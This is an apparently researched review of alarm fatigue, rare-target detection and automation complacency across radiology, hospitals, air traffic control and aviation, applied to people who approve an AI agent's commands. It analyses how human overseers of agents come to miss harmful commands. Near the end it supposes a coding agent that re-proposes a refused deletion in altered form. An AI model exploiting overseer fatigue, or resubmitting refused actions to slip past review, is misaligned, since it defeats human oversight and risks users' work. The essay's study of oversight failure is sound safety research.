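If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, this factor is 1 when half the pictures contain a target and 49 when 2% do. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the factor at 2% is 1 again, and a person who has become more reluctant to report a target is making a mistake. Overseers of agents are often in this position, because refusing a harmless command wastes a minute, while approving a harmful one may destroy a week's work.

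The shift goes the other way when targets are very common. In a simulated baggage search quoted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), false alarms rose when 98% of bags contained a target.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. On average, people's criterion for reporting a target was 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, and their sensitivity did not reliably change. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction, because effects were larger in small studies and fewer than half of the eligible results had enough data to include.

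Caruso and colleagues also found that telling participants after every trial whether they were right made the shift about one standard deviation larger. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that no target was present. In two of the applied tasks they discuss, spotting road hazards and spotting cancerous blood cells, a reliable shift appeared only when people got feedback. Laboratory experiments may therefore overstate the problem for jobs in which people seldom find out whether they were right. Overseeing an agent falls somewhere in between. Nobody tells the overseer that a harmless approval was correct, but the work continues without trouble, and it isn't clear whether the overseer learns from that as they would from explicit feedback.

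The effect also occurs in experts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe gave radiologists 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer. They also slipped the same 100 cases into a hospital's ordinary screening work over many months. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in ordinary work, more than twice their rate when half the cases had cancer.

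The rarity of each kind of target also seems to matter. Players of Airport Scanner, a mobile game, searched bags for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a report by the Association for Psychological Science, says that players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The underlying study, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that the detection rate rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. If this carries over to overseeing agents, a programmer who has learned to catch careless deletions may still miss the first command that sends a password to a stranger.

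### Inserting known targets

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it made people more willing to report a target but no better at recognizing one.

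Airports use a more gradual version called threat image projection, in which the system adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener of each one afterwards. In the field study by Buser and colleagues, screeners saw about one of these in every 45 bags. The pictures make threats less rare and let the employer continuously measure each screener's catch rate. Unlike the laboratory feedback, this feedback covers only X-rays that showed a threat. That may be the better design, because Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which feedback that emphasised misses made people more willing to report a target.

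The evidence that inserted targets improve detection of real ones is weaker than their use suggests. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a study of simulated screening, found that inserted targets did not raise sensitivity above that of double screening.

Adding known dangerous commands also uses up attention. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's prompts is harmful. Adding 19 such commands per 1,000 real prompts would raise the share of harmful prompts to 2%, and adding 110 would raise it to 10%. If Fleck and Mitroff's results without the extra key carried over, going from 2% to 10% would cut misses from 31% to 19%. That is about 750 extra prompts for each additional harmful command caught. This could still be worthwhile when a miss is disastrous, but a pause for second thoughts would take much less of the programmer's time.

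In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), rewarding targets unequally helped people find rare ones, but a target's frequency affected the search more than its reward did.

### Trusting an aid too much

People also miss events because they expect a machine to catch them. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

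After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures. When monitoring was their only task, however, they caught failures very efficiently regardless of the routine's reliability. Complacency in this experiment reflected how people divided their attention among several tasks. Someone who approves an agent's commands while doing their own work also has to divide their attention. A visibly erratic agent might keep them more alert, but this is not a practical reason to make an agent worse.

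*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that both novices and experts become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't prevent this. It also finds that training and instructions don't stop people from following an aid's bad advice.

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) asked participants in a laboratory to search mammograms with computer prompts that marked suspicious areas. Participants missed fewer cancers when a prompt was right, but missed a large proportion when it marked the wrong place. This resembles the rational inattention example, in which a person with a helpful but imperfect aid stops checking whatever it hasn't flagged.

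### Alarms that cry wolf

An aid can lose people's trust by warning too often. In experiments collected in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them with another. Their physical signs of fear, such as a raised heart rate, were weaker the second time. This is good evidence that a false alarm makes the next warning less frightening, but a person can feel calmer and still do what the warning requires.

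In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006), Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm: compliance, which means responding when it sounds, and reliance, which means taking no action while it is silent. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and monitored the drone's systems using automatic alerts. False alarms mainly reduced compliance. When the alerts missed failures, the main effect was on reliance, so participants checked the gauges themselves and had less attention left for their other tasks.

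It makes sense to judge a detector's alerts separately from its silence. Most alerts from the example detector described at the beginning are false, but when it is silent, the chance of harm is only about 1 in 19,000, so it is reasonable to trust its silence while doubting its alerts.

Compliance and reliance don't seem to be fully independent. In a 2007 follow-up by Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley, 32 students did a tracking task while an aid helped them monitor a system. An aid prone to false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more than an aid prone to misses. False alarms may do more damage because they are easier to notice than misses.

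Wickens and Dixon also reviewed earlier experiments and estimated that an aid has to be about 70% reliable before people do better with it than without it. That figure is hard to apply to rare dangers. If reliability means the share of all judgements that are correct, the detector above is 95% reliable even though fewer than 2% of its alerts are real. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* discusses this gap between the specifications of military and security detectors and their users' experience, and concludes that such detectors can still be useful as one part of a tiered system.

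### Telling the causes apart

Distrust of an alarm and the rarity of real events are easy to confuse, because real events are rare when most alarms are false. In *Characterizing Human Performance*, Speed, Wheeler and colleagues designed an experiment in which the two coincide. Participants classified 1,000 alarms at a simulated site as attacks or as nuisances such as animals, and the last alarm was always an attack. In their slides on the work, the researchers conclude that analysts develop a "no threat" bias when most alarms are false, though they acknowledge shortcomings in this experiment.

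People affected only by the rarity of attacks still examine each alarm but want more evidence before calling it an attack, whereas people who distrust the alarms may not examine them at all.

Approval prompts mix in the effect of time as well. Anthropic's testers blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands after fifty or more prompts than at the start, but by then they had also worked for longer, seen how rare real danger was and dismissed many needless questions. To separate these causes, an experimenter could vary one at a time:

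- Give people the same prompts at the start of a session, at the end, and after a rest. If the rest restores their catch rate, the problem is time on task, and shorter shifts or a slower pace should help.
- Keep sessions short and change only how many prompts are harmful. If people miss more when harm is rare, inserted targets or a chance to take back an answer are the better remedies.
- Keep the session and the share of harmful prompts the same, but tell people that the prompts come from a program with a good or a bad record. If the record makes a difference, the program needs fewer false alarms, and a rested reviewer will still ignore it until it improves.

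Workplaces seldom allow such clean comparisons, which is a limitation of the records from hospitals, air traffic control and computer security.

### Students, simple tasks and low stakes

Many of these experiments used students or other volunteers, but that is probably not their main weakness. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in how far the criterion shifted, and the radiologists' results suggest the same.

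It is less clear whether the low stakes of laboratory experiments affect their results. Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where an experimenter assigns a dull monitoring task to people with no reason to care about it. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars also detect fewer critical events as time passes. But they also cite a study of mammogram reading that found no decline in sensitivity over time, and suggest that the higher stakes might explain this. That finding is hard to reconcile with the curve Zhang and colleagues used, in which radiologists' performance declines. These conflicting results from one profession don't establish that important work prevents the vigilance decrement, or that the decrement always occurs.

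The biggest difference between these experiments and overseeing an agent is the task. Anyone who looks in the right place can see a tool in a picture, but a harmful command may look exactly like a safe one, so the false-alarm rates of well under 1% in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment are unlikely to carry over. Real dangers may also be much rarer than laboratory targets. Most of the rare-target conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had base rates between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%. Participants in a detection experiment can also be fairly sure that the experimenter has planted something for them to find, whereas a programmer may go months without seeing a prompt that should be refused.

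## Hospital alarm and alert records

Hospitals are a good place to study alarm fatigue because researchers can count the warnings staff receive and how staff respond. The two main kinds of warning are bedside alarms and on-screen alerts. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, breathing or blood oxygen crosses a set limit, and a nurse decides whether to go and look. Electronic health records show an alert when a doctor prescribes a drug that may be dangerous for the patient, or a reminder when the patient is due for a vaccine or test, and the doctor accepts or overrides it. These on-screen alerts are closer to an agent's approval prompts because they interrupt someone in the middle of another task and disappear with a click.

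### Alarm counts in intensive care

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. These audible alarms averaged 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

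Four nurses with doctorates examined 12,671 alarms for serious heart rhythm disturbances and judged 88.8% false. The proportion ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm. These figures are shares of alarms, whereas a false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm.

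Even a true alarm may need no response. The monitors gave 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. Of these, 502 were true, but 334 of the true alarms came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode automatically. Guidelines do not call for drug treatment of episodes shorter than 30 seconds, and only 12 of the other 168 lasted that long. All 12 were life-threatening, so about one in 320 ventricular tachycardia alarms signaled an emergency of this kind.

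A few patients set off many of the alarms. One accounted for 45% of the alarms that the nurses judged, because most of the electrodes gave a weak signal and the monitor missed heartbeats that another electrode picked up clearly. Another patient, with a persistently irregular heartbeat, set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days because nobody had adjusted the settings. The 88.8% figure therefore doesn't describe a typical patient, and a hospital may be able to remove many alarms by fixing a few sources. The same could be true of an agent that repeatedly sends prompts about one harmless command.

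Drew and colleagues counted the needless alarms nurses were exposed to but did not measure how the nurses responded, so their data cannot show whether the exposure made nurses slower or less careful.

### How quickly nurses respond

Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed patients' rooms at a children's hospital in Philadelphia to study how nurses respond to alarms. Nearly all the alarms on ordinary wards in their 2015 study needed no action, according to The Hospitalist. A larger study in 2017 included 38 nurses and 100 patients. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that 50 of the 11,745 alarms in that study, or about 1 in 235, were actionable.

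When the nurse was outside the room, the median response time was 10.4 minutes after statistical adjustment. It varied a great deal with the circumstances:

| Faster responses | Minutes | Slower responses | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 | Nurse has more than two | 10.6 |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse has a year or more | 8.8 |
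| Patient's earlier alarms needed intervention | 5.5 | They did not | 10.7 |
| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family present | 11.7 |

The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. This is evidence against the simplest account of alarm fatigue, in which each needless alarm makes a person slower to answer the next.

Bonafide and colleagues think the nurses used rules of thumb to judge which alarms were likely to be emergencies. The strongest evidence is the average response time to actionable alarms, which Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* puts at under one minute. Slow responses were mostly to alarms that could wait. A nurse might also reasonably take longer if a parent is at the bedside and can call for help.

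Sensible triage probably explains much of the delay, but alarm fatigue may also contribute. The average for actionable alarms is based on at most 50 events, too few to show how often nurses miss an emergency altogether. Two hours is also a short time to look for habituation in people who have heard such alarms for years. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded twice as fast as the others, which is consistent with habituation building up slowly. But they may also have been worse at telling which alarms could wait, and the study can't separate these explanations. Responses also became slightly slower with each hour of a shift, which fits the laboratory findings on time on task, although nurses may have had more to do later in the shift.

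The effect of workload is hard to isolate for a similar reason. A nurse with one patient has more time to respond, but hospitals usually give a patient a dedicated nurse because the patient is very ill. The gap between 3.5 and 10.6 minutes therefore reflects both the nurse's free time and the patient's condition.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) measured how response times changed with the number of alarms, using 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour added one second to the median for the most severe alarms, while only 4.8 extra alarms an hour added one second for less severe ones.

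Technical alarms, such as those for a loose electrode, rose from about 100 an hour at 5 a.m. to 350 in the afternoon. On these estimates, an increase of 250 alarms an hour would delay the response to a severe alarm by about 2 seconds and to a less severe one by 52 seconds. Busy staff seem to have answered severe alarms promptly and let less severe ones wait.

This is reassuring, with some reservations. Someone can confirm an alarm by pressing a button on the monitor, without examining the patient. Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were true. The departments also had more staff when there were more alarms, which may have hidden a larger effect.

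In interviews, one nurse compared the alarms to the boy who cried wolf. A physician said that when the nurse is away, the others may not act on an alarm because they assume it is someone else's problem. Cutting the number of alarms wouldn't fix that, but making one person responsible for them might.

### Deaths linked to alarms

Occasional disasters can happen even when responses are fast on average. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, collects reports of serious harm to patients. Its *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) counts 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Patients died in 80 of them and suffered permanent loss of function in 13.

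The alert also describes a death in 2010. A man was in intensive care with a head injury when his heart rate rose and his blood oxygen fell, setting off alarms. Staff responded only after an hour, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. He had suffered irreversible brain damage, and the hospital withdrew life support several days later.

Nobody can calculate a death rate from these reports. Hospitals mostly submit them voluntarily, and the Joint Commission warns that they cover only a small proportion of actual events. The actual number of events in that period would be about 980 if hospitals reported one in ten, or 9,800 if they reported one in a hundred. The reports also don't include the number of patients monitored or alarms sounded, one of which is needed as the denominator of a rate. An increase from one year to the next could mean that more patients were harmed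 or that more hospitals reported events. A separate US Food and Drug Administration database lists 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010, but it is also affected by underreporting, and we can't add the two totals because the same death may appear in both.

The Joint Commission names alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor, but the hospitals reported several others. In 36 events someone had inappropriately turned an alarm off, in 30 the alarm system was missing or inadequate, in 25 staff could not hear the alarm in some areas, and in 21 the settings were wrong. An event could have more than one of these factors. Turning alarms off may be a result of fatigue. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a research review, describes studies in which staff deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because the burden had become unsustainable.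 Reducing alarms everywhere would be the wrong response, because patients needed more warning where the alarm system was missing or inadequate.

### Why doctors override alerts

Doctors override most of the alerts they see when prescribing. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite an earlier systematic review in which override rates ranged from 49% to 96%. Attentive doctors who receive mostly useless alerts would also override most of them, so high override rates do not establish alert fatigue, though they are often cited as evidence of it. The evidence that the alerts help patients is also weak. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review of studies up to the end of 2024, takes as its premise that the effect of these alerts on patient outcomes is unproven.

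Ancker and colleagues compared two explanations for high override rates. The first is overload, in which people have too much work or too many uninformative alerts to pick out the important ones. The second is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert as they get used to it. If overload causes the overrides, hospitals should remove uninformative alerts or reduce the workload. If desensitisation does, it might help to retire old alerts or change how they look.

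The data came from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in primary care clinics in and around New York, who received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders. But acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

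Ancker and colleagues looked for desensitisation by following six new reminders from the month they appeared. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. This is fairly weak evidence against desensitisation, because the clinicians were already getting more than 4,000 reminders a year and may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

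The finding about additional reminders may reflect simple dilution rather than overload. If an average visit has 0.6 reminders worth acting on, a clinician who never tires and accepts exactly those will accept 19% of reminders at the study's median of 3.2 per visit. With one more useless reminder per visit, the same clinician will accept 14%, a drop of 24%, despite being just as attentive. That drop is within the confidence interval of 18% to 40% around the study's estimate of 30%.

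Dilution could also explain the effect of repeats, if repeated reminders are less often useful. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it. Some were probably dismissing the repeats by habit, but others may have had a good reason for the first override that still applied. Either way, the clinic gains little by repeating the reminder unless something has changed. Reusing an earlier answer is riskier with a command such as `npm test`, because its effect can change.

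Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts, too many to review for whether each override was appropriate, but smaller studies give some clues. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* looks at 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Prescribers overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken this type of drug before, but only 4% when they had not. This makes sense if the patient had tolerated the drug well, though it doesn't prove that the next prescription was safe. The yearly override rate did not rise steadily from 2020 to 2024, staying between 34% and 40%. The emergency department had the lowest rate, at 4%, compared with 52% in family and internal medicine, a difference that is hard to explain by workload alone.

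The reasons people give for overriding an alert are not always reliable. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 60% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 88% of these overrides, the reason they chose was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. If they did so, the alert had worked despite the override. But they had to pick a reason from a list to get past the alert, and some may have picked whichever was quickest.

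Timing also affects whether people accept an alert. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician described opening a patient's chart with a specific goal and not wanting to deal with an unrelated alert. The reminders in the New York clinics usually appeared when clinicians opened a chart, so some of the low acceptance may be due to interruption rather than the number of reminders. Some participants in the interview study reported less fatigue from useless alerts, and one explained that staff didn't rely on the hospital's current alerts because they were so ineffective.

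### What happened when hospitals cut alarms

If too many warnings make people careless, removing the useless ones should improve responses to the rest. A higher response rate afterwards is not enough to show this, because removing alerts that people already override raises the rate even if they treat the others as before. In one hospital study that Ancker and colleagues describe, pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. If the hospital had removed 50 of the 93 overridden alerts in every 100, the pharmacists would have overridden 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%, without changing how they responded to any of them.

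Training intensive care nurses to manage alarms had a similar result in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. Recorded alarms fell from 694 to 522, and the share that got an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. An effective response meant that a nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. The number of effective responses fell slightly, from about 270 to 245, so the share rose only because ineffective responses fell more, from about 424 to 277. This could still be an improvement if the alarms that disappeared were needless. The study compared the same setting before and after the training, so other changes could also have affected the result.

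Some needless alarms are easy to identify. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms from blood-oxygen monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A short delay before the alarm sounds would remove many of these, but it would delay the warning of every real emergency by the same amount. Changing the settings may not be enough. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) reports that new default settings and a standard training session did not reduce alarm fatigue in one intensive care unit.

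Another approach is to have someone else sort the alarms first. In Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized cardiac telemetry monitoring slashes alarm fatigue saves lives*, a central unit monitored the heart signals of 99,048 patients over 13 months and notified ward staff about four times per patient. Emergency teams responded to 3,243 patients in that period, and 979 of them had a change in heart rhythm or rate in the hour before. The central unit detected the change and accurately notified the ward in 79% of those cases, but this figure does not show how much better the unit did than nurses would have done alone. The other 70% of emergencies had no such change in the preceding hour, so even perfect monitoring of the heart signals would have given no warning in that time.

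Software can also sort alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a narrative review, describes machine-learning filters that suppress some alerts based on how each prescriber has responded to earlier ones. Only single-site studies support their feasibility. A filter trained on overrides may learn to hide the alerts that tired doctors wrongly dismissed. An agent that learned which questions to skip from a careless overseer's approvals could make the same mistake.

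*Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 publications, including an earlier review of seven studies of "intelligent" alarm systems. The earlier review reported fewer false alarms, faster responses and less alarm fatigue among nurses. Ong and colleagues treat these as secondary findings from very different studies and conclude that the effects on patient safety remain uncertain.

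A randomised trial of a different kind of alarm did measure harm to patients. Many hospitals fit beds and chairs with pressure pads that sound an alarm when a patient at risk of falling gets up. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) studied 18 Melbourne wards that used these alarms heavily. Each ward began with its usual practice, then switched at a randomly assigned time over ten months to using either fewer alarms or none, though staff could still use one if they judged it essential. Some wards required the nurse manager's permission for each alarm.

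Before the trial, a committee of hospital managers and clinicians decided that up to 2 extra falls per 1,000 patient-days would be an acceptable price for avoiding the cost and disturbance of the alarms. The results were:

| Change from usual practice | Extra falls per 1,000 patient-days (estimate) | Upper confidence limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer alarms | 0.22 | 2.00 |
| No alarms | 0.90 | 3.68 |

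With fewer alarms, the upper limit was just under 2 before rounding, so Pu and colleagues could conclude that reducing alarms was acceptable by the committee's standard. They could not conclude this about removing the alarms altogether, but they also didn't show that removal caused more falls. Patients on wards that aimed for no alarms reported less disturbed sleep.

The wards often missed their targets. Those assigned to use fewer alarms were in the intended range in only 22 of 45 monthly measurements, and those assigned to use none were in range in 29 of 45. This matters more than it would in an ordinary trial because success here means finding no large increase in falls, and any extra falls caused by the change are harder to detect when wards don't fully make it.

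## Aviation alert records and accident investigations

Radar and simulator records cover many aviation alerts, so researchers can use them to calculate how often people respond correctly. Accident investigations add detail about single failures, which they reconstruct almost second by second.

### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft may come too close. Many of these alerts are unnecessary. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of the alerts in en-route control, which handles aircraft between airports, were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports an extreme case from West Africa, where expert reviewers judged 313 of 315 alerts over 11 months to be false.

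Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar records of 497 alerts to test whether false alarms make controllers ignore real conflicts or respond to them slowly. They checked whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long the response took, and whether the aircraft came closer than the rules allow. Although 47% of the alerts were false, facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true ones, or more aircraft too close together.

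The likely reason is that controllers weren't relying on the alerts. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before the alert appeared, because they were already following the aircraft and had seen the conflict coming. An overseer who looks at an agent's work only when a prompt appears can't notice a problem before then.

The alerts were also fairly trustworthy by the standards of other fields. About half were true, whereas only 1 in 235 alarms in the Philadelphia hospital study needed action. The result therefore doesn't show how controllers would behave if nearly every alert were false. The nuisance estimates by Friedman-Berg and colleagues can't show this either, because they rely partly on how often and when controllers responded. If a tired controller ignored a real conflict, this method might count the alert as a nuisance.

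### Collision-avoidance instructions

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and warns pilots of possible collisions. It first gives a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "level off" that pilots should begin to follow within about five seconds.

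For EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used radar data from over nine million flight hours to check whether pilots did so. They found 1,256 initial instructions, about one for every 7,200 flight hours. They then compared each aircraft's rate of climb or descent with the required rate at 8, 12 and 16 seconds, leaving out instructions that had already ended or that they couldn't assess:

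| Time after the instruction | Number assessed | Followed | Too weak | Opposite direction | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 1,032 | 38% | 24% | 34% | 4% |
| 12 seconds | 875 | 55% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| 16 seconds | 706 | 58% | 11% | 11% | 20% |

The 8-second test is strict enough to fail a pilot who responds as expected. A pilot in level flight who takes five seconds to react and then accelerates at the expected rate needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required descent, for a total of 8.1 seconds. Many of the apparently opposite responses were also temporary. At 8 seconds, pilots were flying opposite to 315 of the 759 level-off instructions, compared with 132 at 12 seconds. Only 64 instructions ended between those times, so pilots must have corrected at least 119 of the opposite responses.

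Lateness doesn't explain everything, though. Of the 42 climb instructions that lasted at least 16 seconds, pilots followed only six correctly and climbed too fast in another seven. Michalski and Drozdowski also found that aircraft passed each other with more vertical space when pilots followed the instruction than when they didn't.

Other measurements give different rates. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, earlier estimates of how often pilots failed to follow instructions ranged from 1% to 35%. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) report that pilots complied for 96.6% of an instruction's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of simulator runs. A brief lapse counts as a failure on the second measure but hardly affects the first, so a single catch rate for human overseers would need a precise definition of a correct response.

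Alarm fatigue is an unlikely explanation for these failures, because a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get an instruction only about once every ten years. Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance at high altitudes as well as low ones. Pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft at high altitudes, so the common view that pilots ignore instructions at low altitude because they can see it and judge for themselves probably does not fully explain the problem. Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the reasons. Some pilots may have thought the instruction unnecessary, since most instructions were to level off, and TCAS typically gives this instruction to aircraft that are rapidly approaching their assigned altitude, where they would level off anyway.

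Lack of practice may also contribute. In the survey on SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, pilots trained for the less common instructions, such as climbing through the other aircraft's altitude, only around 30% of the time. Pritchett and Fleming tested airline pilots in a simulation of busy traffic arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth. They found that a training programme was effective, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. If an agent rarely asks questions, as Tong advises, people may pay more attention to each one but, for lack of practice, not know how to respond.

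### Pilots' attention between alerts

Pilots also have to notice problems that set off no alert. Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler observed airline pilots doing routine monitoring for *Vigilance Impossible* (2015). Unlike performance in many laboratory tasks, the pilots' monitoring did not get worse over long periods, but other jobs often interrupted it, and they then missed things. When nothing interrupted them, they reported a lot of mind wandering. They tried to limit this to moments when it would do little harm, but if no such moment came, their minds wandered anyway and they missed things.

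In the laboratory experiments on automation complacency, people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. But the pilots Casner and Schooler studied had lapses whether or not they were busy, so freeing an overseer from other work may not be enough to keep their attention on an agent.

### The Boeing 737 MAX safety assessment

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) helped with both investigations. While they were still under way, it published *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report on one part of the problem, the assumptions about pilots in the aircraft's safety assessment.

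The aircraft had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high relative to the airflow. MCAS did this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Pilots could stop MCAS from moving the stabiliser at all with two cutout switches elsewhere in the cockpit.

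When Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and carry out the right procedure from memory. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed such assumptions. Boeing rated the hazard "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and this rating determined the safety requirements the system had to meet.

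Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the control column increase and saw the nose drop. But Boeing didn't simulate the faults that might make MCAS do this, such as a bad sensor reading. In both accidents, a bad reading also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, as well as the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The accident crews therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, unlike the test pilots, who had only one.

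The NTSB compared three flights on which the fault occurred:

- On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew countered MCAS several times before noticing the pattern. The captain used the cutout switches, turned them back on, saw the problem return, and switched them off again. The crew landed safely.
- On Lion Air flight 610, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but not fully in the last few cases.
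- On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them soon after the second activation. The nose was still set too low, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the data suggest that the switches were back on, and MCAS activated again.

None of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. It noted a similar problem on Air France flight 447 in 2009, where French investigators found that a succession of failure messages had not allowed the crew to diagnose the fault quickly.

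Boeing's assessment and Carey and Everitt's proof of no net harm both depend on assumptions about people. The proof uses the vigilance condition to conclude that the human asks for shutdown whenever they should. Boeing used assumptions about pilots to conclude that an MCAS fault would be no worse than "major". In both cases, the reasoning may be sound, but its conclusion about the real system is only as reliable as those assumptions. Testing them with people isn't enough if the test leaves out what makes the job hard. For example, a developer who showed rested programmers a single dangerous command would learn little about what they would approve during a busy afternoon.

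The Lion Air crew were paying attention, since they countered MCAS more than 20 times. In Carey and Everitt's model, one request shuts an obedient system down for good, but MCAS stopped each time the pilots used the switches on the control wheel, then started again. The crew had to work out which of two ways of stopping it would last, while dividing their attention among several other alerts. A coding agent that accepted a refusal and then proposed the same deletion in a slightly different form would put its overseer in a similar position.

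MCAS had no goals and did not choose to resist the pilots, so the accidents are not evidence about whether an AI system would accept correction. The pilots also had to act within seconds to prevent harm, which makes them more like someone who watches an agent work and has to interrupt it than someone whose approval the agent waits for.

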